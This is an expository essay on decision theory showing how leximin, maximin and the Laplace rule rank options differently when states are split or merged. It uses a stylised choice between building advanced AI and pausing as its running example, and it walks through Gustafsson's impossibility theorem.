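# How the individuation of states and outcomes changes leximin rankings

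## Leximin and the three parts of a decision table

Leximin is a rule for ranking options when the chooser does not know what each one will lead to. It ranks one option above another if its worst possible outcome is less bad. If the worst outcomes tie, it compares the next-worst, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule compares outcomes one position at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Economists first used it to compare distributions of welfare among people, and decision theorists later adopted it for choices without probabilities. A problem with this later use is that the ranking can change when someone describes the same possibilities differently, either by dividing them into more or fewer cases or by changing which outcomes count as equally bad.

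This matters most when the worst outcomes tie, as they do in the choice between building advanced AI and pausing if both could end in human extinction. Leximin then ranks the two options by the next-worst outcomes that differ.

### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are options, the courses of action under comparison. The columns are states: ways the world might be that do not depend on which option the chooser takes, and that settle what each option would lead to. Each cell holds an outcome, which is what results from one option in one state. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, an introduction for university students, uses a traveller who may or may not take an umbrella:

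| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Heavy suitcase; clothes stay dry | Heavy suitcase; clothes stay dry |
| Leave it at home | Light suitcase; clothes get soaked | Light suitcase; clothes stay dry |

The states must form a partition of the possibilities, meaning that they exclude one another and together leave nothing out. The usual term "states of nature" is slightly misleading because, as Hansson points out, the states also cover what other people will decide. This will matter below, where one of the unknowns is a rival's behaviour.

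The options in the rows must exclude one another, and the chooser usually has more of them than the table shows. Someone deciding about AI, for example, could build slowly, or pause for two years and then build. Hansson calls it voluntary closure when the chooser decides in advance to consider only certain options. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a ranking of two options doesn't show how either compares with those left out.

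The table does not yet include what the chooser knows about the states. Hansson distinguishes four situations. Under certainty, the chooser knows which state obtains. Under risk, the chooser has a probability for every state, and under uncertainty, only partial knowledge of the probabilities. Under ignorance, the chooser has no probabilities. Some older textbooks call this last case "uncertainty". Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls that usage unfortunate, since a gambler who knows the odds is also uncertain in the ordinary sense.

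Complete ignorance of the probabilities is a strong assumption. Hansson's traveller knew that the probability of rain was between 5 and 99 per cent, and many people have estimates about AI that are at least that definite. Leximin is a rule for a chooser who has no such estimate, or who does not trust the one they have enough to act on it.

### From maximin to leximin

The simplest cautious rule for choosing under ignorance is maximin. It ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and treats two options as equally good when those tie. For the traveller, the worst outcome of taking an umbrella is a heavy suitcase, and the worst outcome of leaving it behind is soaked clothes. Soaked clothes are worse, so maximin favours taking the umbrella.

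The trouble comes with ties. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give an example in which a manager must assign five tasks to five workers, one each, and each worker has said on a scale from 0 to 1 how much they like each task. The first worker likes nothing better than 0.4, so no assignment can have a minimum above that. Three of the possible assignments look like this:

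| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Assignment B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Assignment C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

All three have the same minimum, so maximin ties them, even though B is as good as A for three workers and better for the other two. Maximin therefore ignores a difference that matters. Likewise, when the columns are states instead of workers, maximin can be indifferent between two options even though one is at least as good in every state and better in some. Strong dominance requires preferring the better option in such a case, so maximin violates it.

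Leximin repairs this. The procedure is:

1. For each option, list its outcomes in all the states from worst to best. An outcome that occurs in two states goes on the list twice.
2. Compare the first entries of the two lists. If they differ, the option with the better entry ranks higher, and the comparison is over.
3. If they tie, go to the second entries, then the third, and stop at the first difference.
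4. If the lists match all the way, the options are equally good.

When we apply leximin to the workers, the lists for A and B first differ at the fourth place, where A has 0.6 and B has 0.7, so B ranks higher. C's list is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8. It matches B's until the fifth place, where C has 0.8 and B has 0.7. Leximin therefore ranks C first, then B, then A.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the outcomes of option x in the n states, arranged from worst to best, and likewise y₁, …, yₙ for option y. Then x ranks above y exactly when there is some place r at which xᵣ is better than yᵣ, while xᵢ and yᵢ are equally good for every i smaller than r. The economist Amartya Sen gave this definition in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), with people in place of states. His definition also includes the instruction to list repeated outcomes separately, since tied people take successive places,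 in any order.

Hansson classes leximin with maximin among the rules that require only preferences, meaning a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Other rules require utilities, numbers that also measure how much better one outcome is than another. If the traveller values dry clothes with a heavy suitcase at 15, soaked clothes at 0 and dry clothes with a light suitcase at 18, the average across the two states is 15 with the umbrella and 9 without it. A rule that compares averages therefore recommends the umbrella. If the 18 becomes 40, the average without the umbrella rises to 20, and the same rule recommends leaving it behind. Leximin recommends the umbrella in both cases because the order of the outcomes is the same.

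The ranking must put the outcomes from all states on a single scale, though, because leximin may need to compare what one option gives in the first state with what another gives in the third. Using so little information also has a drawback, since leximin ignores every place above the first one where the lists differ, however many of those places favour the other option. Hansson notes that people often describe both rules as extreme prudence or pessimism.

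### Where the rule came from

John Rawls proposed that a just society should arrange its inequalities to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members, a requirement he called the difference principle. Sen read it as a maximin rule for welfare and amended it in a footnote to *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* in 1970, a year before Rawls's book came out. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, explains that Sen could do this because Rawls already had a manuscript in 1968, when the two taught a joint course at Harvard with the economist Kenneth Arrow. Sen amended the rule because, as in the workers' example, plain maximin can violate the Pareto principle, which favours a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. The short name "leximin" dates from the 1976 paper.

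Rawls formally accepted the amendment but expected never to need it. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999; first published 1971) states a "lexical difference principle" that moves from the worst-off group to the second worst-off and so on up, cites Sen's footnote, and then sets the principle aside. Rawls argued that in a real society, if the better-off stand to gain significantly, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain down, so exact ties at the bottom will not arise. Whatever its merits for wages and taxes, this argument does not apply to extinction, because nobody can pass part of a good outcome in one state of the world down to the people of another state in which everyone has died. The choice between building and pausing therefore depends entirely on the tie-breaking clause.

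Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, extended leximin to individual choice. Earlier work on ignorance had assumed that preferences obey the standard axioms for gambles with known probabilities, which Maskin found odd in a theory that rejects probabilities. Maskin dropped this assumption and kept only an ordering of outcomes. The proof treats each state as a person, with an option's outcome in that state as the person's welfare, and applies an existing theorem about societies.

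Only leximin and its mirror image, which starts from the best outcomes, can meet all five of these conditions. The ranking of options must stay consistent as options are added or removed, respect strong dominance, and not depend on how the states are labeled. Only the order of outcomes may matter, and states in which all the options do equally well must make no difference. This result assumes that the ranking of outcomes has either infinitely many levels or just one. Adding a sixth condition, that the chooser does not always act as if the best possible outcome will happen, leaves only leximin.

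The translation from people to states leaves out a difference between them. A society has a definite number of people, but the number of states depends on who draws up the table. Maskin remarks in passing that there are many ways to describe nature.

### Why states must not depend on the choice

Thoma illustrates states with the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. The relevant states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. Which one is true is outside the person's control and doesn't depend on whether anyone moves aboard. "The boat suffers storm damage while I live on it" could not be a state, because it can only come true if the person chooses to live on the boat.

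"The pause fails" has the same fault. If the chooser builds, there is no pause to fail, so the cell for building in that column has no clear content. Restating the event as "a pause would fail if the chooser tried it" fixes this. That conditional can be true even if nobody ever pauses. It depends on such things as how close a rival is to building advanced AI and what the rival would do with the extra time. A rival who would speed up only if the chooser paused causes no difficulty, because the state includes how the rival would respond to each choice. Similarly, "our AI escapes control" should become "our AI would escape control if we built it".

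Leximin can give misleading rankings when the choice affects which state occurs. In a table with two columns, "humanity dies out" and "humanity survives", every option scores extinction in the first column, so the ranking depends entirely on which option is better if humanity survives. The table omits the chooser's influence on whether humanity survives.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory allows states whose probability depends on the act. For this reason, Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents it as an improvement on Leonard Savage's theory, which made decision tables standard. But Jeffrey's theory handles such states with probabilities, and a chooser under ignorance has none. For leximin, the states must be worded so that they don't depend on the act.

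### Build or Pause

Suppose a government or a leading laboratory can either develop advanced AI now (Build) or hold off (Pause). Let 0 stand for human extinction, 1 for a poor but survivable future, 2 for a good one and 3 for a very good one. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | State U: the chooser's AI would escape control; a pause would hold | State F: a pause would fail; the chooser's AI would be controllable | State N: neither danger is real |
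|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In U, building the AI kills everyone, while pausing gives the chooser time to build it properly. In F, a rival uses the pause to build an AI that causes extinction, while building first keeps the rival in check but leaves the world tense and diminished. In N, the two options have the same result.

From worst to best, Build's outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and Pause's are 0, 2, 3. Maximin ties the two options because both have 0 as their worst outcome. Leximin goes on to compare the second-worst outcomes and ranks Pause higher because 2 is greater than 1, so the third outcomes are not compared.

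The table leaves out a fourth combination, in which the chooser's AI would escape and a pause would also fail. Strictly, a partition should include it, but adding it doesn't change the ranking here, since both options lead to extinction in that state and each list gains another 0. Removing state N doesn't change the ranking either. With only U and F, the lists are 0, 1 and 0, 3, and Pause still ranks higher because its second value is larger.

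The ranking of Pause above Build also depends little on leximin's pessimism. Suppose we swap Pause's outcomes in U and F, so that it gives 0 in U and 3 in F. Someone who has no probabilities for the states has no reason to value this altered Pause differently from the original, and Gustafsson makes this idea a formal condition on rules for choice under ignorance. But the altered Pause matches Build in U and N and beats it by 3 to 1 in F. So anyone, pessimistic or not, who accepts the swap and strong dominance and keeps a consistent ranking will rank Pause above Build.

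That argument depends on counting U and F as one state each and on giving the two extinctions the same value. Both are choices made in drawing up the table. The table lists F as a single state, although a pause might fail in several different ways, and dividing F into two would put a second 0 on Pause's list. Both extinctions score 0, although the chooser's own AI kills everyone in one case and a rival's does in the other. If either were even slightly worse than the other, the worst outcomes would no longer tie, and maximin would decide between the options by comparing those outcomes alone.

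## What splitting or merging states does to the ranking

The Build/Pause table has a single column, F, for "a pause would fail". Suppose someone divides it by a further detail, namely whether the rival whose AI causes extinction is a company or a government. Pausing leads to extinction in both cases, and building leads to the same poor but survivable future in both, so each new column has the same entries as F:

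| | U: the chooser's AI would escape control | F1: a pause would fail because of a company | F2: a pause would fail because of a government | N: neither danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Build's outcomes, ordered from worst to best, are now 0, 1, 1, 2, and Pause's are 0, 0, 2, 3. Both lists start with 0, but Build's second outcome is 1 and Pause's is 0, so leximin ranks Build above Pause. This reverses the ranking from when F was one column, even though the options and the dangers are the same.

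Dividing U as well restores the original ranking. If U1 is an escape during testing and U2 an escape after release, and each option has the same outcome in both, Build's list becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and Pause's becomes 0, 0, 2, 3, 3. The lists first differ in third place, where Pause has 2 and Build has 1, so Pause ranks higher. Dividing F into three instead of two would then give Pause a third 0 and put Build ahead again.

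F1 and F2 are duplicate states. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls a state duplicate if every option under consideration has the same outcome in it as in one particular other state. Split-invariance requires that adding or removing duplicates never changes the ranking, and Gustafsson notes that leximin violates it. He traces the requirement to the 1954 version of *Games Against Nature* by the mathematician John Milnor. An earlier paper with the same title, issued as a research memorandum (Milnor 1951), compared rules for such choices by the axioms they satisfy.

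Splitting a state by a detail that is irrelevant to the decision can reverse a leximin ranking. In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) describes Alice, who must choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without knowing which one Bob will attend. Meeting him at Bach is worth 2 to her, meeting him at Stravinsky is worth 1, and missing him is worth 0. With one state for each concert Bob might choose, her possible payoffs are 0, 2 for Bach and 0, 1 for Stravinsky, so leximin ranks Bach higher. But Alice also doesn't know which of two football teams Bob supports if he is a Stravinsky lover. If she splits that state by team, the payoffs become 0, 0, 2 for Bach and 0, 1, 1 for Stravinsky, and leximin ranks Stravinsky higher. Nehama concludes that a rule with this property is ill-defined as a model of rational choice.

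### Counting the worst states

All these reversals happen because leximin prefers the option that has the worst outcome in fewer states when the worst outcomes of two options tie.

Suppose Build and Pause have the same worst outcome, *w*, which occurs in *a* states under Build and *b* states under Pause, where *a* is smaller than *b*. If we list each option's outcomes from worst to best, both lists begin with *a* copies of *w*. The next outcome is better than *w* for Build but still *w* for Pause, so leximin ranks Build higher, whatever the rest of the lists contain.

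If a and b are equal, leximin compares how many states each option has with the next-worst outcome, and continues upward until the counts differ. The option with fewer states at that level wins. In the original table, each option had one state of extinction. Build also had one state with outcome 1 and Pause had none, so Pause won.

States in which both options lead to extinction add the same number to each side and cancel out, so dividing one of them into a hundred parts would not change the ranking. Dividing N does not change it either.

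The rule applies only when the worst outcomes tie. If they differ, leximin ranks the options by their worst outcomes, which splitting cannot change. Maskin states a weaker form of split-invariance that leximin does satisfy. It requires that duplicates make no difference when no outcome of one option is exactly as good as any outcome of another. Maskin needs this condition to single out leximin when the ranking of outcomes has only a limited number of levels. The condition does not cover the choice between building and pausing, because the two extinctions count as equally bad, so duplicates can still change that ranking.

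### How splitting can make either option win

If each option has at least one state in which it alone leads to the worst outcome, leximin can rank either Build or Pause first, depending on how the states are split.

Let a be the number of states in which only Build is catastrophic, b the number in which only Pause is, and c the number in which both are. Build has the worst outcome in a + c states and Pause has it in b + c. Dividing one of the states in which only Pause is catastrophic into k duplicates raises Pause's total to b + k − 1 + c and does not change Build's. We can choose k large enough that b + k − 1 is greater than a, and then Build wins by the counting rule. For instance, if only Build is catastrophic in five states and only Pause is in one, dividing that one state into six is enough. Similarly, dividing a state in which only Build is catastrophic into enough duplicates makes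 Pause win.

The proof needs enough duplicates, and splitting states by irrelevant facts creates them. A yes-or-no question whose answer doesn't affect the outcomes, like the one about Bob's football team, can split a state in two. Ten independent questions of this kind can split it into 1,024.

The proof depends on the condition stated at its start. Suppose Pause led to extinction only in states where Build did too, and Build led to extinction in at least one more. Splitting a shared state would add equally to both counts, and splitting a state where only Build is catastrophic would add only to Build's, so Pause would win however the states were divided. To argue from leximin for pausing under every division, someone would therefore have to show that a pause can never cause an extinction that building would have prevented. To argue for building in the same way, they would have to show that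 building can never cause an extinction that pausing would have prevented, and neither claim seems plausible.

### The number of states and their probability

Leximin takes into account how many states lead to catastrophe, although a common criticism is that it doesn't. That criticism is true of maximin, which, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, considers only the worst outcome an action may yield. If Build led to extinction in one state out of a thousand and Pause led to extinction in the other 999, maximin would rank them equally, while leximin would rank Build higher because it leads to extinction in fewer states. But leximin ignores how likely the states are, so a nearly certain state and a barely possible one each add one entry to the list.

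The cost of this is easy to see if we attach probabilities to the table with F divided in two:

| | U | F1 | F2 | N | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | |
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2% |

Build leads to extinction in one state and Pause leads to extinction in two, so Build ranks higher under leximin, even though the chance of extinction is 40 per cent with Build and 2 per cent with Pause.

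Leximin is defined without probabilities, but when options have the same worst outcome, its first tie-break ranks them as if all states were equally likely. The option with fewer worst states ranks higher, and under equal probabilities that option also has the lower chance of the worst outcome. If each of the four states had a probability of one quarter, Build would have a 25 per cent chance of extinction and Pause a 50 per cent chance, so a chooser who wanted above all to avoid extinction would pick Build, the option leximin also ranks higher.

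Someone who knew those four probabilities would have no use for leximin, so a defender can reply that the example is unfair. But a chooser who cannot assign a probability to any state may still have good evidence that U is much more likely than F1 and F2 combined, and leximin provides no way to use that evidence.

Complete ignorance doesn't justify the counting either. If the chooser's ignorance is a reason to give U and F the same weight, it is equally a reason to give U and F1 the same weight, since the chooser also knows nothing about how likely F1 is. But F1 is only part of F, so the two equal weightings can both be right only if F2 has no weight, and ignorance gives no reason to drop one weighting rather than the other.

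The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever too ignorant to assign even vague probabilities, because rules that do without them lead to terrible choices. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, he imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion, who knows no more about its contents than you do, offers a deal. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, you pay a penny. Otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin you should refuse, because refusing has no outcome as bad as losing a penny. Leximin gives the same result, because it compares other outcomes only when the worst ones are equally bad. One could agree with Schwarz about the bag and still hold that forecasts about advanced AI are too poor to act on, but then the defence of leximin depends on how poor the forecasts are, which is an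 empirical question.

### The Laplace rule has the same weakness

The Laplace rule gives every state equal probability and maximizes expected utility. Gustafsson shows how a split affects it with two options and two states:

| | S1 | S2 | Expected utility with two states | Expected utility after S2 splits in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

With two states, each has a probability of one half, and Option 1 leads by an average of 5 to 4. After the split, there are three states with a probability of one third each. Option 1 then averages 4 (from 8, 2 and 2) and Option 2 averages 5 (from 1, 7 and 7), so the ranking reverses. The game theorist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to the Laplace rule. Gustafsson replies that the objection would count against too many rules, since an impossibility theorem shows that every rule meeting a few plausible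 conditions has the same fault.

The Laplace rule is in one respect more sensitive to splitting than leximin. Leximin ranks Option 1 higher both before and after the split because Option 1's worst outcome is 2 and Option 2's is 1. Splitting can change a leximin ranking only when the worst outcomes are tied, but it can change a Laplace ranking without a tie. If each option does better than the other in some state, adding enough copies of a state that favours one option will make its average higher than the other's, because each copy adds the same advantage to its total.

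Denœux gives an example with five stocks and three economic scenarios. One of the stocks is never better than another and drops out. Of the remaining four, the Laplace rule picks the fourth, whose average payoff is 41, narrowly ahead of the second at 40.3. Dividing the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars raises the second stock's average to 42.5 and lowers the fourth's to 36.25, so the rule switches to the second. An investor who later learned that Mars was lifeless would go back to three scenarios and switch back to the fourth. Leximin picks the first stock throughout, because the stocks' worst payoffs are 23, 2, 1 and 22, with no ties, and dividing the scenario doesn't change them.

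The difference largely disappears when extinction is at stake. Suppose the utilities are 0 for extinction, 90 for a poor future, 95 for a good one and 100 for a very good one. In the original table, Build averages about 62 and Pause 65. With F divided in two, Build averages about 69 and Pause about 49. The Laplace ranking reverses at the same point as the leximin ranking because extinction is so much worse than the other outcomes that the number of extinction states dominates the average. If the utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3, F would have to be divided into four before Build came out ahead.

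Maskin's results help explain why the two rules behave alike. The Laplace rule satisfies all but one of the conditions that together single out leximin. The exception is the condition that the ranking depend only on the order of outcomes. If we replace it with the requirement that the ranking never jump when utilities change gradually, only the Laplace rule satisfies all the conditions.

Defenders of equal probabilities have an answer to splitting. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, first derives those probabilities from two axioms. Suppose three lottery tickets pay Build's outcomes in the three original states in rotated orders (0, 1, 2; 2, 0, 1; and 1, 2, 0). Someone with no idea which state is more likely has no reason to prefer any of the tickets. Because the tickets are equally good, Sinn's independence axiom implies that a lottery that hands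 out each ticket with probability one third is as good as holding the first ticket, which pays the same as Build, for certain. But whichever state is true, this lottery gives each outcome with probability one third. So the chooser should value Build as if its three outcomes had known, equal probabilities.

The argument starts from a given list of states, so a list of four would give each state a probability of one quarter. Sinn deals with this by arranging cases and subcases in a tree, where each branch's probability is divided equally among the branches that grow from it. U, F and N get one third each, and F1 and F2 get one sixth each, so splitting F does not change the average. In Gustafsson's example, the same method would give the two halves of S2 a quarter each, and Option 1 would still lead by 5 to 4.

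This removes the effect of later splits, but the answer still depends on the tree. Sinn discusses the eighteenth-century mathematician D'Alembert, who distinguished three cases for two tosses of a coin: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. Giving each case a probability of 1/3 makes the chance of at least one head 2/3, but the correct chance is 3/4. A tree that splits on the first toss and then on the second gives the cases their correct probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Sinn concedes that D'Alembert should have used 1/3 for each case if he saw no reason to think any of them more likely than the others.

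A harder case comes from Leonard Savage. An urn holds two white balls, two black balls or one of each, and someone draws both. If these three states are equally likely, the chance of drawing one of each colour is 1/3. If white-then-black and black-then-white count as separate states, making four equally likely states, it is 1/2. Sinn proposes giving each way of dividing the states a probability of one half, which makes the answer 5/12. This procedure is consistent, but its result depends on which divisions the chooser has thought of.

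We could apply the idea to leximin by counting F1 and F2 as half a state each. The chooser would then compare the total weight of the catastrophic states, and splitting F would no longer affect the ranking. But these weights would function as probabilities, and the chooser turned to leximin because they had no probabilities for the states.

Dividing states more finely can also make evidence irrelevant to the ranking. Schwarz imagines someone who has seen a thousand ravens, all black, and must place a free £1 bet on whether the next raven will be black or some other colour. Because there are more ways for it to be another colour, a Laplace rule that treated each way as a separate state would favour betting against black. Schwarz raises this as an objection to a version of the rule that distinguishes states very finely. Leximin would also favour betting against black. The worst outcome of either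 bet is winning nothing, and with four possible colours, the bet on black wins nothing in three states, while the bet against it wins nothing in only one.

### Why maximin is immune

Maximin uses only the lowest number in an option's row. A duplicate adds a number that the row already contains, so the lowest number stays the same. Pause's worst outcome is 0 whether its row is 3, 0, 2 or 3, 0, 0, 2.

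Maskin includes split-invariance among the conditions that characterize maximin, and says it captures the idea of complete ignorance better than the others. A chooser who has no idea how likely a state is should learn nothing new from dividing it. Nehama also notes that maximin passes the test that leximin fails in Alice's case.

Maximin is immune to splitting and merging states, but it ranks Build and Pause equally in every version of the table, including one in which Pause leads to extinction in 999 states and Build in one. It also violates strong dominance, a fault that leximin was meant to fix. Set-based leximin, which lists each distinct outcome once, is immune for a similar reason and can break some ties, but it violates strong dominance too.

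### Merging states

Merging the duplicates F1 and F2 back into F reverses the split and loses no information about outcomes, because each option has the same outcome in both. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) states a condition called coarse-graining invariance, under which it should not matter whether two worlds are listed separately or together if each of the two options being compared has the same outcome in both worlds.

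Whether states are duplicates depends on the options in the table. Suppose we add a third option of pausing and also barring companies from building advanced AI. If this would prevent the extinction in F1 but not the one in F2, the two states are no longer duplicates, and merging them would hide the difference between the new option's outcomes.

Merging states with different outcomes creates a mixed cell that needs a value. Nehama points out that when probabilities are available, one can replace two states with a lottery between their outcomes without changing any preference. A chooser under ignorance has no such lottery and needs another convention. One cautious convention is to score each cell by its worst outcome.

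Consider a different set of dangers. In state A the chooser's AI would kill everyone, in B it would do serious but survivable harm, and in C it would be safe but a pause would fail. Someone then merges A and B into a single state, "the chooser's AI would do harm", and scores each cell by its worst member:

| | A | B | C | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

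With three separate states, the lists are 0, 1, 3 for Build and 0, 2, 3 for Pause, so leximin ranks Pause higher. After the merger, only the merged state and C remain. Build's 0 and 1 become a single 0, and Pause's 2 and 3 become a single 2. The lists are now 0, 3 for Build and 0, 2 for Pause, so leximin ranks Build higher. Each option has exactly one state of extinction both before and after the merger, so counting catastrophes does not contribute to this reversal.

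Maximin ties the options in both tables. Merging states cannot change its ranking if each merged cell is scored by its worst outcome, because an option's lowest score is still its worst outcome overall. But if we scored merged cells by their best outcome, Build would have 1 and 3 and Pause would have 3 and 0. The table would no longer show Build's extinction outcome, and even maximin would prefer Build.

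Mergers of this kind are hard to avoid in practice. "The chooser's AI would escape control" covers many possible events, some that would kill everyone and some that people would survive. An analyst who writes a single 0 in that column has already chosen how to score a mixed cell.

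## Whether any rule can ignore how states are split

A chooser who dislikes leximin's sensitivity to how states are split could use a cautious rule that is split-invariant. Several exist, but each lacks some other desirable property, and a theorem of Gustafsson's shows that this is unavoidable. Whether to keep leximin therefore depends on how strong the case for split-invariance is and on which other properties we would lose by requiring it.

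### The case for split-invariance

Two advisory committees with the same evidence, options and ranking of outcomes can disagree under leximin solely because they drew up their tables differently. If one uses the original Build/Pause table and the other uses the version with F divided in two, leximin ranks Pause higher for the first committee and Build higher for the second.

Milnor called this requirement column duplication. Gustafsson reports that Binmore kept that name and that Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, call it independence of duplicate states. Maskin calls it deletion of repetitious states and considers it the condition that best captures complete ignorance.

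Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, explain why someone might want a rule that ignores how states are split. They sought a criterion for a chooser with no prior information favouring any state. Theories of subjective probability assign a weight to each state on a fixed list, but Arrow and Hurwicz chose not to presuppose such a list. If no list has special status, there is no reason to treat a ranking that depends on the list as the chooser's ranking of the options.

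Binmore's defence, as Gustafsson reports it, is to ask why someone completely ignorant about the states should accept a principle that treats two duplicates as different states with equal probabilities. Binmore was objecting to the Laplace rule, but his objection is as much a problem for leximin, which adds a separate entry for each duplicate. The problem is worse when nobody can settle the list of states in advance. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore takes up Savage's view that his own theory applies only to a "small world", in which the chooser can always foresee the possibilities before acting, and the future of advanced AI is not such a world.

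### Listing each outcome once

The obvious fix is set-based leximin, which lists each distinct outcome only once. As Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) define it in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, the rule orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares two such lists place by place. If one list runs out before any difference appears, the longer list ranks higher.

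A duplicate state adds no new outcome to the set, so splitting cannot change the ranking. Build's set is {0, 1, 2} and Pause's is {0, 2, 3}, whether or not F is divided in two. Pause ranks higher in both cases because its second-lowest outcome is 2 and Build's is 1.

The trouble appears when we compare Build with a worse version of itself. Suppose Careless Build leaves out the safeguards on which control of the AI depends in F, so that everyone dies there too:

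| | U | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Careless Build | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Build is as good as Careless Build in U and N and better in F, so strong dominance requires preferring it. But set-based leximin ranks Careless Build higher, because the second entry is 2 in its set, {0, 2}, and only 1 in Build's set, {0, 1, 2}. Survival in F adds a poor outcome, 1, to Build's set, while extinction in F adds nothing to Careless Build's set, which already contains 0.

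Adding a state in which the options do equally well can also change the ranking. Suppose one option gives 0, 1 and 3 in three states and another gives 0 in all of them. Set-based leximin compares {0, 1, 3} with {0} and ranks the first option higher because the second set runs out first. If we add a fourth state in which both options give 2, the sets become {0, 1, 2, 3} and {0, 2}, and the ranking reverses. Ben Larbi and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that set-based leximin fails a condition they favour.

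Their paper is about choosers who cannot list states and know only which outcomes each option might have. For such a chooser, violating strong dominance is less of a fault. Suppose there are four outcomes, from A (best) to D (worst), and one action leads to A or C while another leads to B or D. If the first action leads to A in the state where the second leads to B, and to C in the state where the second leads to D, the first is better in both states. Someone who knows only the sets {A, C} and {B, D} cannot make that comparison, since the first action might lead to C where the second would have led to B. The chooser between Build and Careless Build, however, knows that the two options differ only in F, and a rule that ignores this leaves out the most useful fact they have.

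The same repair fails for the Laplace rule. The repaired rule would give equal probability to each distinct outcome of an option rather than to each state. Gustafsson considers two options with outcomes 2, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 1 in the same three states. Both have the distinct outcomes 1 and 2, so both average 1.5 and they tie, although the second option dominates the first. With other numbers, the dominated option ranks higher. For example, 0, 0, 3 averages 1.5 over its two distinct outcomes, while 0, 1, 3, which dominates it, averages about 1.33 over its three.

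### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson's theorem rules out every repair that keeps a few other plausible conditions. According to the theorem, no rule can satisfy all five of these:

- Expansion consistency: adding another option to the table never changes how two options rank against each other.
- Pairwise state symmetry: suppose there are only two options, and one has the same outcomes as the other except that two states have exchanged theirs. If the chooser thinks neither of those states more probable than the other, the options are equally good.
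- Split-invariance.
- Strong dominance.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Binmore regards four of these as indispensable. The exception is strong dominance. In its place, he requires only that the chooser prefer an option that is better in every state. So Gustafsson has to persuade Binmore to strengthen just one condition.

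The proof goes through four small choices, which Gustafsson numbers Three to Six. Situation Three has two options and two states:

| Situation Three | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 |

Exchanging the outcomes of S1 and S2 turns Option 1 into Option 2. By pairwise state symmetry, they are equally good.

Situation Four divides S2 into two duplicates, S2′ and S2″:

| Situation Four | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
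|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By split-invariance, Options 1 and 2 are still equally good. Situation Five adds a third option:

| Situation Five | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By expansion consistency, the presence of Option 3 leaves Options 1 and 2 equally good. Situation Six removes Option 1:

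| Situation Six | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Exchanging the outcomes of S1 and S2″ turns Option 2 into Option 3, so they are equally good here by symmetry. They are also equally good in Situation Five, by expansion consistency.

In Situation Five, then, Option 1 is as good as Option 2, which is as good as Option 3, so by transitivity Option 1 is as good as Option 3. But Option 3 matches Option 1 in S1 and S2″ and is better in S2′, so strong dominance requires preferring Option 3. The five conditions therefore cannot all hold.

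The contradiction has the same source as the problem with giving U the same weight as both F and F1. S1 has the same weight as all of S2 in Situation Three but only the same weight as S2″ in Situation Six, and strong dominance requires S2′ to have some weight. Ordinary probabilities avoid this contradiction. If S1 and S2 each have a probability of one half, S1 is more probable than S2″, so the symmetry condition does not apply to Situation Six.

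Every rule for choice under ignorance must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, and Situation Five shows where several of them do so. The table includes the protective criterion, which compares worst outcomes only over the states where two options differ:

| Rule | Options 1 and 2 | Options 2 and 3 | Options 1 and 3 | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Equal | Equal | Equal | Strong dominance |
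| Set-based leximin | Equal | Equal | Equal | Strong dominance |
| Leximin | 2 higher | Equal | 3 higher | Split-invariance |
| Laplace rule | 2 higher | Equal | 3 higher | Split-invariance |
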